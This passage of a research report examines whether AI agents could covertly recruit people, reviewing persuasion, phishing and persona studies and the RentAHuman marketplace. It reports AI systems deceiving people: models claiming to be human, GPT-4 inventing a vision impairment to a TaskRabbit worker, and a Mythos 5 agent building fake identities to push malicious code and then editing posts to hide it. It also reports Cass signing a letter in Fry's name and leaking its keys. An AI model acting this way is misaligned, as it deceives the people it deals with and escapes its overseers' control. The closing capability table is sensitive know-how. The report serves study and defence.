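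In questionnaires at the end of the week, participants reported trusting the AI more than their other partner (p = 0.007). If people trusted both equally, chance would produce a gap at least that large about seven times in a thousand. The difference was clearest for emotional trust. The difference in how reliable the partners seemed could have been due to chance (p = 0.076). One participant described the AI's company as "almost addictive".

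The agent kept up its false identity despite some bad mistakes. It forgot a participant's name and introduced itself a second time, and people accepted the excuse that it was forgetful. One participant asked whether her new friend was using AI to reply, and believed the answer that the friend was typing between work projects. But when the researchers revealed that one of the two partners had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. Choosing between two partners is also much easier than suspecting one. Still, the conversations contained enough clues for most participants to identify the AI once they were told there was one.

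On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless phone app. The AI got 46% of participants to install it, and the human partners got 18%.

The finding about compliance is less firm than the finding about trust. With 22 participants, the compliance percentages amount to about ten people who did what the AI asked and four who did what the human partner asked. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 65% for the AI and from 7% to 39% for the human partners, so the ranges overlap. Because the same people received both requests, the strength of the result also depends on how many installed both apps. If all four who complied with the human partner also complied with the AI, chance alone would produce such a gap about 3% of the time. If nobody installed both, it would do so about 18% of the time. The requests also differed, since the AI recommended a productivity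 app and the human partners a puzzle app, each with its own pretext.

Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, mostly for lack of time or interest, so the results describe those who were willing to keep chatting. The researchers had also told everyone to talk to both partners every day, whereas a real recruiter has no such help and loses most people at the first message. Other limits of the study may have made the AI perform worse than it would elsewhere. The participants were mostly educated people with ties to a university, whom the researchers expected to be harder to fool than typical victims. Both models are also several generations older than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing by July 2026.

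### What the scam compounds have already handed over

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance-baiting operations, mainly in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 had been low-level scammers, most of them victims of trafficking. The other 30 included managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

The interviews suggest that most of the work is conversation. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% made first contact with victims or built their trust, following scripts and quotas. The researchers think language models could take over this work. The figure is a share of one division's staff, so it does not show that software could replace 87% of the labour in every such operation.

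From late 2024 the team also asked about AI, and all 34 people it interviewed in that period reported using ChatGPT every day. Scammers pasted in a victim's messages and asked for a reply, a translation or a more polished tone. Each request looks innocent on its own, like an errand given to an unwitting courier. For the same reason, three commercial content filters identified none of 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations as scams. One filter flagged nearly a fifth of them, but only because it misclassified friendly remarks as something like harassment.

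None of the insiders described an operation that had automated the whole trust-building stage, and some said that trafficked workers cost less than a model. Once a victim trusted the persona, the workers passed the conversation to a senior specialist, who asked for the money. Managers thought this step too important to leave to software, because the specialist had to improvise when a victim resisted. A case officer faces a similar moment when turning a harmless arrangement into a secret one. Dickson Yeo, who recruited Americans for Chinese intelligence through a false consultancy, travelled to the United States to have that conversation in person.

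### Changing an opinion

Larger studies have measured persuasion more precisely, though in much shorter conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Participants were not told which they were talking to. The models included Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

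The AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Professional canvassers did slightly worse than the debaters. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters study and practise against the AI that had beaten them, which narrowed the gap to 4.1 points.

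When the researchers limited the AI to replies of roughly human length and speed, it lost its advantage and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Without those limits, it wrote replies of about 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. Its advantage apparently came from making more factual claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

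Nobody can type 294 words in a second, so an AI pretending to be human has to write more slowly and lose its advantage over the experts. Participants did rate the slower version as more human-like. It was still as persuasive as a coached debating champion, and software can hold hundreds of conversations at once. The WhatsApp agent also wrote slowly and briefly, and participants liked it for listening rather than for its knowledge.

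When the researchers contacted participants again after a median of ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders was too small to detect. A recruiter who needs someone to believe a story for a year would have to keep talking to them.

### Getting a signature, a donation or a click

A recruit has to act, and opinion studies are a poor guide to whether people will. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Participants talked with an AI model for about seven minutes about a real petition, which they could sign by leaving the conversation for another website and entering a name and email address. They were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one experiment, and 19.7 points in the other, than people who had chatted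 with an AI about something neutral. The models included GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures, and across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the two effects were almost uncorrelated (0.05). Packing the conversation with information changed opinions effectively, but in the second experiment it got fewer signatures than any of the seven other strategies. Some of those seven were close to the influences in Burkett's RASCLS, such as building on small commitments, and all seven got similar results. The researchers suspect that getting people to talk to an AI at all is harder than finding the right technique.

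Most of the people the AI persuaded to sign already supported the cause. This fits false-flag recruitment, in which the recruiter pretends to serve a sponsor the target already favours. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether an AI could get people to act against their own views.

The result was similar for donations. In the debating researchers' last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI raised about 15 pence more per person than the canvassers. The researchers did not slow the AI down for this test, so it is unclear whether it would have kept its advantage while passing as a person. When they offered participants a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a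 detectable effect on what people gave.

These actions took a minute or two and cost almost nothing. When participants in one of the petition experiments could raise extra money for the organisation by clicking a screen up to 100 times, the conversation with the AI added an average of 2.3 clicks, and that result depended on a single petition about child poverty. This is a small test of how much tedious work people will do after a persuasive chat, but it gives a recruiter little reason to expect much.

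Phishing requires even less of the target, who only has to click a link or reveal a password. Spear phishing tailors the message to one person. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) sent emails to 101 participants in four groups. The click rate was 12% for control emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails by a fully automated AI tool, and 56% when a human helped the tool. With roughly 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a substantial difference between the AI and the experts.

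*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger field test, which targeted 7,741 employees of a German university. The software searched the web for each address, wrote a short profile and composed an email. About 10% of the recipients clicked, compared with about 4% for generic emails. But a senior researcher who spent seven minutes on each of 100 emails got a click rate of 24.2%.

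The AI's emails cost about three cents each, or 30 cents per click, while the researcher needed about half an hour per click. The AI's emails are clearly better for a sponsor who can use anyone, but a sponsor who needs one particular harbour pilot gets a single attempt, so the researcher's more careful letter may be worth the time.

Czybik's team used small models that can run on an attacker's own machines, including versions of Llama and Mistral, and did not try to find the best one. The university had also warned its employees to expect phishing. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from the Berlin research institute behind the study, gives both as reasons to expect higher rates outside the experiment. But the university had also set its spam filter to let the emails through, which a real attacker could not count on.

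More information about the target did not help. People with the longest profiles clicked about half as often as the rest, apparently because the models turned long profiles into vague paraphrases. A human officer would probably have picked the one detail that mattered. Larger models may do so too, but this study cannot show whether they do.

No one in these experiments was asked to go anywhere, carry anything or take a risk. People can click a link in a moment of inattention, but someone sent on an errand has hours to think, and a friend or spouse has time to ask about it. The couriers who drove the parcel across the Baltic states did so for an old shipmate or a godfather. Hackenburg and colleagues note that all their persuaders were strangers to their listeners, and that an AI may have no such advantage over someone the listener already knows and trusts.

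### Will a model admit to being one?

If models refused to pose as human, an AI agent could still hire people, but it would have to do so openly as an AI. Wynne, in *Is This a Bot?*, finds that European and American disclosure rules and the companies' own policies are all based on the principle that people should know when they are talking to an AI. In tests, however, the models usually did not make sure people knew.

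In a separate test, Gressel and colleagues gave the WhatsApp agent's instructions to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They asked each model five direct questions, such as whether it was a bot, 20 times each. In 300 attempts, no model disclosed that it was an AI. The instructions told the models to keep up a human persona, so the result shows that they followed the instructions of whoever set them up.

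Wynne's result matters more for an AI that acts on its own. All eight flagship models in that test hid that they were AI when the operator told them to. Seven also claimed to be human without being told to when the task rewarded it. An agent trying to fill a job could therefore start lying if it found that applicants preferred a human employer, even if nobody had planned a deception.

Whether a model keeps up a false identity also depends on the role it is given. In *Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs*, Diep (2025) had sixteen models with freely downloadable weights play human professionals and asked them, in 19,200 trials, where their expertise came from. According to the paper's summary, models playing a financial adviser disclosed that they were AI 60.1% of the time, but the rate changed with the profession even when the questions stayed the same.

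Researchers or machines wrote the questions in most such tests, and real people may ask differently. In *RealityTest*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, working at AISI, asked 784 people from 49 countries how they would check whether they were talking to a machine. They collected 3,152 questions in five languages, some typed and some spoken, and built a new test from them.

AI systems can pass convincingly as human in conversation. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* describes an experiment in which judges chatted with a person and a model side by side, and the model could seem the more human of the two. "The Turing test is a game about lying for the models," said Jones, one of the researchers, who added that they seemed to be really good at it. The judges knew that one of their partners was a machine, whereas most people who answer a job advertisement have no reason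 to suspect that they are talking to one.

### The maintainer who said no

In July 2026 an AI agent invented people to pressure a stranger, without being asked to. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI had given them access to the real internet and switched off some of the developers' safety filters.

An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, created several false identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged it, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code. Another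 person suspected that the code was malicious and opened it only in a secure environment.

This is much closer to a case officer's work than a chat about public policy is. The agent chose its targets, built a cover and tried to repair it under questioning. The cover failed with people who routinely review strangers' code and had good reason to be careful. AISI thought it failed only narrowly in several cases, because the outcome depended on someone being alert.

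AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In some runs, a faulty instruction had led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge by permitted means, but agents also took unsanctioned actions when their instructions were correct. AISI is unsure how far the agent understood it was dealing with real people, so the runs do not show how often this would happen in ordinary use. Semafor's *Anthropic, OpenAI models attempt to fool humans* points out that, under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive". The incident suggests that a model trained on such a rule can still break it when a lie seems useful for the task.

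The agents were also careless with their own secrets. One left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created. Later agents found the messages and followed the instructions, but anyone else could have read them too.

### Cass and the man called George

An AI agent failed at both outreach and secrecy in an experiment by the mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis. They gave the agent, called Cass, email, social media accounts, a payment card and about two weeks, according to Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026).

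Cass could do a lot without help. It designed a mug with a programmers' joke on it and opened an online shop. When asked to report a pothole in Greenwich, it complained to the council and then, on its own initiative, wrote to Fry's member of Parliament and signed the letter with Fry's name. It had more trouble buying 50 paperclips, because it could not get past checks meant to keep bots out, and it ran up more than $100 in computing costs trying.

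Fry's team then told Cass that they would switch it off and erase its memory unless it sold a mug by nine the next morning. Cass wrote to a newspaper's technology editor, saying that it was an AI and would be switched off at nine. It also wrote to the Science Museum in London and posted repeatedly on social media, but nobody bought anything.

This was a test of one agent selling an unappealing product on a single night, with no human seller for comparison. Cass had also told the truth about what it was, so its failure is not evidence of how well a false identity would have worked. The test does show that getting a stranger to reply is different from persuading someone who has agreed to talk, as participants in the other experiments had, usually for pay. Kenneth Yeo, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, makes a similar point about extremist groups in *When AI Agents Recruit* (2026). He thinks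 existing models are persuasive enough, but that an automated recruiter would also need working accounts and a believable way to make first contact. He found no evidence that any group had organised the use of chatbots for radicalisation.

Cass did worse at keeping secrets. In a WhatsApp group, the team introduced a software engineer called George and told Cass not to share anything sensitive with him. George was Fry, using another phone number. He told Cass that its memory was about to be wiped and that only a full disclosure could restore it. Cass gave him its usernames, passwords and access keys, then posted them on a public website.

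Fry had in effect approached the agent under a false flag. The agent had recently been told explicitly to keep things from George, but it set that instruction aside after a single story about an emergency.

An agent may also give away secrets when nobody is trying to trick it. In October 2026 the testing company Vals AI told six AI assistants to recover £350 for a train journey after the deadline for claims had passed. *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that one assistant told five companies about a private family illness to gain leverage. An agent working for a covert sponsor could likewise reveal the sponsor's secrets if doing so seemed likely to get the job done.

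### Why an agent that can be fooled is a poor keeper of secrets

Part of the problem is that the owner's orders, a stranger's messages and the contents of a web page all reach a language model as text, and the model has to work out which to follow. Training improves that judgement but does not guarantee it. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tested AI agents that handle email and found that, under the worst instructions, they could fall for phishing more than 97% of the time, compared with about 9% to 20% for people in simulated attacks. The researchers had searched for instructions that would make the agents fail, so 97% is not a normal rate. But the result shows that an agent's caution can depend heavily on a few lines of instructions, which its owner may never have tested.

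Maginnis says an agent becomes unsafe when it combines access to private data, access to the internet and exposure to instructions from people it should not trust. An AI recruiter would have all three. To write to Marta, the retired pilot, it would need her file, the story behind Northquay Research and some way to pay her. It would also have to read the replies, so Marta, a suspicious neighbour using her computer, or an investigator who had answered the same advertisement might persuade it to follow their instructions.

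If investigators worked out which model an AI recruiter was using, they might be able to rent the same model and try a thousand false stories on it before sending the best one to the recruiter. They cannot rehearse this way on a human case officer, who can also stop replying and ask a colleague if he has doubts. Human officers still believe false stories, though, and the Trust deceived whole intelligence services for years.

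Intelligence services tell a cutout very little to limit the damage if he talks, and a sponsor could do the same with software. An agent without the sponsor's name could not reveal it. But the agent would also have less to say when Marta asked who reads her reports, and every detail it invented would be one more to remember the next time she asked.

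## What has happened when AI agents tried to hire people?

Hiring a stranger is much harder than getting a volunteer to install an app during an experiment, because the agent has to find, brief, pay and check the stranger. AI agents have tried to hire people since at least 2023, at first with a lot of human help.

### The TaskRabbit test

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a safety document published with the model in 2023, included a short excerpt in which the model told a TaskRabbit worker that it was not a robot. The excerpt became famous. *The TaskRabbit example*, a later account of the whole sequence by ARC Evals (now METR), which ran the test, shows that people had arranged more of it than most retellings suggest.

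The researchers instructed the model to hire a human to open an account with 2Captcha, a paid service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out. They also gave it a TaskRabbit account, an email address, a phone number, the false name Mary Brown and a debit card with $250 on it. The model had no working browser yet, so a researcher typed and clicked for it, described each page to it in text, and interpreted ambiguous commands leniently.

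GPT-4 wrote the task description, offered $20 and chose a worker, who opened the account in about 15 minutes. When the model tried to log in, it encountered another CAPTCHA and proposed giving it to a second copy of itself, which could not have seen the image either. A researcher deleted that step and wrote in its place that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs.

The worker solved one puzzle, then jokingly asked whether the customer was a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was and should make up an excuse, so it claimed to have a vision impairment, a lie nobody had suggested. The worker solved a second puzzle, but the model left a five-star review and a tip before going back to use the answer, and by then the puzzle had expired. The researcher ended the test there to avoid troubling the worker again.

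So the model never got into the account it had paid for. The researchers had provided the access to workers, the false identity and the money, which are three of the hardest things for an AI sponsor to obtain, so the test is poor evidence that a 2023 model could have hired a worker unaided. It is good evidence that the model would lie to a worker without being told to. In the organisation's next study, by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), researchers no longer helped agents that got stuck, and stepped in only when a model refused a task.

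### Twenty-three people in a park

In the AI Village, a project run by the group AI Digest, several AI agents, each with its own computer, work in public towards a shared goal. In May 2025 the agents chose to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. On 18 June, 23 people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco to hear it.

AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that in the month in between, OpenAI's o3 invented a budget and started looking for a venue, but the agents sent only eight emails to venues in 26 days. One venue turned out to cost $7,500. Later o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people, and all four agents then active spent four days searching for it, although several humans told them it had never existed. The project's staff eventually asked the agents to stop looking for a venue and pick a park.

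The staff provided someone to film the event but left the agents to find a person to run it. Claude Opus 4 emailed two people who had signed up to attend, and both agreed. Meanwhile, Claude 3.7 Sonnet asked on Twitter, and Larissa Schiavo volunteered. In *PRIMARY HOPE*, Schiavo says she first learned of the event from the tweet. Sonnet emailed her a place, a time and a list of duties within 15 minutes. She then wrote three times asking for the guide, not realising that the agents ran for only a couple of hours a day. It arrived at 6:08 on the evening of the event, 22 minutes before she was due in the park.

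Schiavo knew that AI agents had written to her, so she was not an unwitting intermediary. She worked with an organisation that studies whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration, and she agreed mainly out of curiosity. Most of the audience were people she knew or others interested in AI safety. Few of them would have turned up to do a dull errand for an anonymous client.

Because Schiavo knew what the event was for, she could also fix problems with it. She brought her own internet connection because the park has poor mobile coverage. When a branch of the interactive story led to the wrong page, she told the agents, who corrected it. Kovacs could not repair his plan in this way when nobody met him in Vilnius, because he did not know its purpose. At the end of the event, the agents tried to order Schiavo a pizza, but they had no payment card.

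These models are more than a year old, and current models should not be assumed to be as incompetent. Attendance has been slower to improve. AI Digest's *Village Echoes* records 15 human attendees at a later event in San Francisco, on the project's 438th day.

### Shop assistants hired by software

Andon Labs, an AI research company, has gone furthest in letting agents employ people openly. At its café in Stockholm, an agent posted job listings, screened résumés, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers by itself, according to Fortune (2026). An agent called Luna did much the same at Andon Market, a shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026.

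Moneywise reports that Luna had a $100,000 budget, access to a credit card, and instructions to make a profit. It advertised on Indeed, an ordinary job site, and interviewed applicants with its camera off. Felix Johnson, whom it hired, said he had been wary because of AI scams. Andon Labs was the workers' formal employer and guaranteed their pay. Its founders had signed the three-year lease themselves, and its staff still approved large purchases.

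A human signed the lease and a real employer was named on the contract, which removed most of the obstacles that an AI acting alone would face. Even then, finding staff was harder than finding tradespeople. Luna only had to write an email and pay an invoice for the renovation, but Il Sole 24 Ore calls the interviews Luna's Achilles' heel. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, records that Luna lied about what the shop was doing, watched its employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of system errors.

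Supervision also seems to have been weak. In August a part-time employee told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest he had ever had, because his manager was "a damn near non-entity". That may suit a shop assistant, but it would be a problem for a covert sponsor who needs to know whether somebody really counted the warships.

### How an errand travels through RentAHuman

Luna had to use a site built for human employers, but RentAHuman is a marketplace designed for AI agents to hire people. Two software engineers, Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani, launched it in early February 2026.

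An owner first connects an agent to the site through an ordinary programming interface or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking language models to outside tools. The agent can then search workers' profiles by place, skill and hourly rate and write to one of them. It can instead post a task, which the site calls a bounty, with a price, a location and the number of workers wanted. People can also post tasks through the website.

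Workers see the description and apply, and the agent or its owner accepts one or more of them. The worker then does the job and uploads proof, typically a photograph with a time stamp or location data (Becher 2026, *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*). A third party holds the payment in escrow and releases it when the hirer approves the work, which an agent can do automatically.

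The platform already provides three of the six things a covert sponsor would need: a supply of people, a way to pay them and a form of confirmation. It also stands between the parties, as a cutout would. The sponsor hardly needs a cover story, since a posting can leave out the reason for the task. JURIST adds that when an agent splits a job into many errands, nobody at the platform sees enough of them to know the job's purpose.

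The weakest part is confirming that the work was done. A photograph of a gate shows only that someone photographed it, which is enough for a small errand but does little to show whether the worker noticed what mattered.

### What 303 postings asked for

The best evidence on how people and software use the site comes from Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*. On 20 February 2026, less than three weeks after the launch, they downloaded all 303 tasks then visible to the public, the oldest of which dated from 5 February.

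The site assigns each record a code based on how the poster logged in, and the poster cannot choose the code. According to these codes, 204 postings came through the website. The other 99 (32.7%) were programmatic, with 52 coming through the programming interface and 47 through MCP. That share is a minimum because software can also use the website through a browser.

The two researchers then read all 303 postings separately and marked each as relevant to security or not. They discussed their disagreements and left out any posting they still could not agree on. They sorted the relevant postings into six classes of abuse.

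| Class | Postings | Median price per worker | What one posting asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Opening new email accounts in bulk |
| Identity proxy | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews and daily meetings as somebody else |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Telephoning a public library to confirm its opening hours |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account, with places for 500 workers |
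| Help with login codes | 1 | $60 | Assistance with one-time passcodes |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Registering with a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |

The workers in these classes differ widely in how much they know. Someone who sits through a job interview under another person's name knows they are deceiving the employer. Someone who opens email accounts for $15 may suspect a fraud or may not think about it. The person who rings the library has no reason to suspect anything. Seven of the twelve reconnaissance postings came from that one automated system, GroundAssist.

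Other postings in the reconnaissance class resemble errands from earlier cases. An account with the display name "Claude" offered $10 for photographs of a glacier with the location data intact. Another posting asked a worker to find a named person in San Francisco and contact them in person. An account called "Clawdia" wanted someone to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. The Barcelona request may have been a joke or a present, but neither a worker nor the researchers could have told, and the researchers classed it as relevant to security.

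The label "abuse" therefore depends partly on imagining a harmful use. Nothing in the study shows that anyone meant the library harm. But a covert sponsor would also post tasks that look harmless, so removing every innocent-looking errand would not improve the count. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, a site for human employers, to be abusive. The share on RentAHuman was 17% even by the highest count in their own study.

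People were eager to work. The median posting drew 29 applications, the passcode request drew 79, and the most popular posting drew 7,815. But of the 12,049 places offered across the 303 postings, the site had recorded only a few hundred as filled. Of 37 tasks marked as completed, 35 showed no worker.

Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that requesters were getting work done for nothing. One of the researchers applied for a task to follow an Instagram page and included a screenshot showing they had already followed it. Nobody accepted the application or paid. Mehta and Deshkumar call this "engage-then-ghost" and infer from the 35 empty completions that it was widespread. One unanswered application is weak evidence for that. Requesters may also have closed tasks because they no longer needed them or had found someone elsewhere.

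### Were the hirers really AI?

A programmatic posting does not prove an autonomous AI, as Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge, so they look for other signs of automation.

Researchers found three kinds of good evidence that software had posted some of the tasks. The postings came in bursts, and one account published 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds. Many titles were near copies of one another. Some descriptions told workers to send their results to a web address from which software could collect them. None of this shows that software decided what to post, since a person with a spreadsheet of tasks and a short script would leave the same traces.

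One of the signs suggests carelessness more than autonomy. Some return addresses began with 127.0.0.1, which on any computer means that computer itself. A worker who used such an address would have sent the results to their own machine, so the hirer could never have received them. It seems nobody had checked. The researchers read these addresses as a sign of a closed automated loop, and a program probably did write them.

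The finding that software posted a third of the jobs is also limited to that fortnight and a few accounts. The 99 programmatic postings came from only 28 accounts, and the five busiest posted 49 of them. More than half of all the postings dated from the launch week, when developers were presumably experimenting, and the programmatic share fell to 24.3% afterwards.

Mehta and Deshkumar distinguish much the same three possible sponsors as the harbour example does. They found clear evidence of malicious people, no hijacked agents, and what they call suggestive evidence of agents exceeding their instructions. The suggestive evidence includes the soft-drink delivery and seven software and design tasks from an account called "Cursor Agent", named like an assistant in a code editor. The developer using that editor may have asked the assistant to hire people, or may not have known it was doing so.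 The developer's own logs could show which, but the postings don't.

### Seven rules and one false alarm

Mehta and Deshkumar also tested whether simple screening would have caught the abuse. They wrote seven rules that search a posting for warning signs: requests to create accounts, shared login details, contact or payment outside the platform, help with passcodes, impersonation or demands for confidentiality, many openings at low pay, and payment for following social media accounts. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 postings. By the researchers' count, 51 of those were abuse.

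That result doesn't show how well the rules would work on new postings, because they wrote the rules after labelling the same 303 postings and tested them only on those. Anyone who has already read the bad postings can write rules that match them. They could have written the rules from the launch week's postings and tested them on the next week's.

The researchers also changed labels after applying the rules. The rules flagged two postings that one coder had considered borderline, and the researchers reviewed them and decided they were abuse. Without that change there would have been three false alarms. The researchers also left obvious test postings and spam out of the count of false alarms, so a moderator using the rules would have had more to read than the figures indicate.

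A larger problem is that the six classes add up to 35 postings, though the rules supposedly caught 51 cases of abuse. Mehta and Deshkumar write that they assigned every relevant posting to one of the six classes, so the two totals cannot both be right. If 35 is correct, at least 17 of the 52 flagged postings, or about a third, were not abuse.

The measure of agreement between the coders has a similar flaw. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 for deciding whether a posting was relevant. Kappa is (A − C) / (1 − C), where A is the share of items on which two people agree and C is the share on which they would agree by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The coders disagreed on 24 postings, so A is 0.92 and kappa cannot be higher than about 0.84. If each coder marked about one posting in six as relevant, C is 0.72 and kappa is about 0.7. That is still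 reasonable agreement, but the classification is less certain than they report.

Other slips matter less:

- The text gives 50,953 applications, while the breakdown by channel adds up to 29,953. The breakdown is probably right, since its parts fit the percentages beside them.
- The text has 295 of the 303 postings at least partly filled, which is impossible when 168 were still open and 50 had been cancelled. The 295 must be places, which would make 2.4% of the 12,049 on offer. The breakdown by channel says 0.8%.
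- The summary describes the abuse as available for a median of $25 per worker. That is the median for all the postings. Four of the six classes of abuse were cheaper.

The number of tasks that required someone to be physically present matters more here, because an AI would need a body to do them itself. Mehta and Deshkumar give this number as 14 postings but also as 8.3% of the total, which would be 25. With either figure, more than nine in ten tasks on a site that advertised physical work could be done remotely.

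None of the seven rules screens for such errands. The researchers sensibly aimed them at fraud, which was most of what they found on the platform. The study shows that plainly abusive postings stayed up on a new and apparently unmoderated site, and that a few simple rules could have found many of them. It can't show how well screening would detect a harmless-looking errand with a hidden purpose, because nobody knows which of the 303 postings, if any, had one.

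### Reporters who applied for work

Reece Rogers of *WIRED* offered his services on RentAHuman that same February. He didn't make a cent, according to the full title of his article as republished by Ars Technica, *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

Rogers first asked for $20 an hour, well below the site's default of $50, and then for $5. No agent contacted him at either price. He applied for a $10 task that involved listening to a podcast and posting about it, and heard nothing. Wilkins recounts in *Man Lets AI Rent His Body* that an agent then almost immediately accepted Rogers for a $110 job delivering flowers to Anthropic's offices.

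The delivery was a publicity stunt for an AI start-up. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* adds that the agent, called Adi, also wanted him to bring marketing materials. Once Rogers understood this, he stopped replying. Adi sent him ten messages in 24 hours, sometimes half an hour apart, and then emailed him at work. His last job, putting up Valentine's Day flyers, also turned out to be advertising for an AI company.

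Adi had found a willing person in Rogers, offered him good money and given him a simple task. He backed out when he learned its purpose, and Adi's attempts to win him back put him off further. A case officer would have known to wait. Rogers, too, told other people about the odd job, in his case the readers of a magazine.

Becher, drawing on Rogers's article, notes that people at the start-ups closely directed some of the supposedly autonomous agents. Futurism found that within a week of the launch, job seekers had filled the task board with advertisements for themselves.

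### The platform at the end of 2026

RentAHuman's home page claimed more than 787,000 profiles on 3 December 2026. The site had reported 539,000 registered workers in its first two weeks, so most of the growth came then. Creating a profile is free, and the total does not show how many people are still looking for work there. Tani told Becher in March that people had completed more than 5,500 jobs, about one for every hundred workers registered at the time. In October, Pérez Colomé (2026) still called the site's success "symbolic for now" in *Hire a human*.

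Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, a profile by the start-up investor that backs the company, lists a team of three and reports revenue of $20,000 a month after two weeks. Much of that may have come from workers, because the only subscription Becher describes is the $9.99 a month they pay for a verified account. The company now promotes larger projects, such as recording household chores to train robots and supplying labour to an AI-managed laundromat.

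The site has more checks than Mehta and Deshkumar saw in use, and most of them protect the payment. The hirer reviews proof that the job was done before releasing the money. According to RentAHuman's software guide, a dispute freezes the money until an administrator has looked at the case. For some kinds of job, if the hirer does nothing, the payment goes to the worker automatically after the deadline, which should make it harder for a hirer to take the work and disappear.

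The marketplace's home page tells hirers to look at a worker's verification before choosing, but includes no step for workers to check the hirer. According to the software guide, an agent can register without a human operator, though some functions require a verified account. Most hirers must then pay through a conventional card-payment page before work starts. A bank or card company usually knows who holds the card, so it is more likely than the marketplace to have a record of the hirer's identity.

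Workers learn little about who is hiring them. In February, the field meant to show whether the poster was a person or an AI was set to "human" on 300 of the 303 postings, including all 99 programmatic ones. Posters could also change their displayed name at will, and one account had used three names. In October, the information about posters still depended on what each user declared, according to iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026). Liteplo told the outlet that most postings came from people who manage or use AI agents, and only a minority from autonomous systems.

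That autumn somebody stood in a square in Budapest for two hours, for $70, with a sign that falsely read "An AI hired me for this job". A Hungarian artist, Peter Weiler, had posted the task as an art project. In Porto a posting offered €9 for walking in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and filming it. Somebody did it, although the posting gave no reason for the task.

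## Which recruitment methods could an autonomous AI plausibly copy?

An AI agent could most easily copy the small paid errand, and agents have already carried out most of its steps. The second easiest method is commissioning a report by email, and the third is conducting a friendship entirely by text. The other four methods need somebody who can sign papers, turn up in person or legally count as a client. An AI would have to recruit that person before it could use any of these methods.

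The table assumes an agent with an email account, a browser and its owner's payment card, and an owner who never asked it to recruit anyone. "Shown" means an AI system has done this part, or something very close to it, in a test or in public. "Plausible" means there is no obvious obstacle, but nobody has documented an AI system doing it. "Dependent" means a person or an institution would have to supply something the agent cannot produce itself.

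| Method | Reaching the person | Believable cover | Payment | Harmless-looking task | Confirmation | Silence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small paid errand | Shown | Shown | Shown | Shown | Plausible | Plausible |
| Commissioned report | Shown | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible |
| Long romantic or friendly rapport | Plausible | Shown | Plausible | Shown | Plausible | Plausible |
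| Hired licensed professional | Shown | Dependent | Shown | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible |
| False-flag recruitment of an insider | Plausible | Dependent | Plausible | Plausible | Dependent | Plausible |
| Front organisation | Plausible | Dependent | Dependent | Plausible | Plausible | Dependent |
| Job rehearsed in person | Plausible | Dependent | Plausible | Dependent | Dependent | Plausible |

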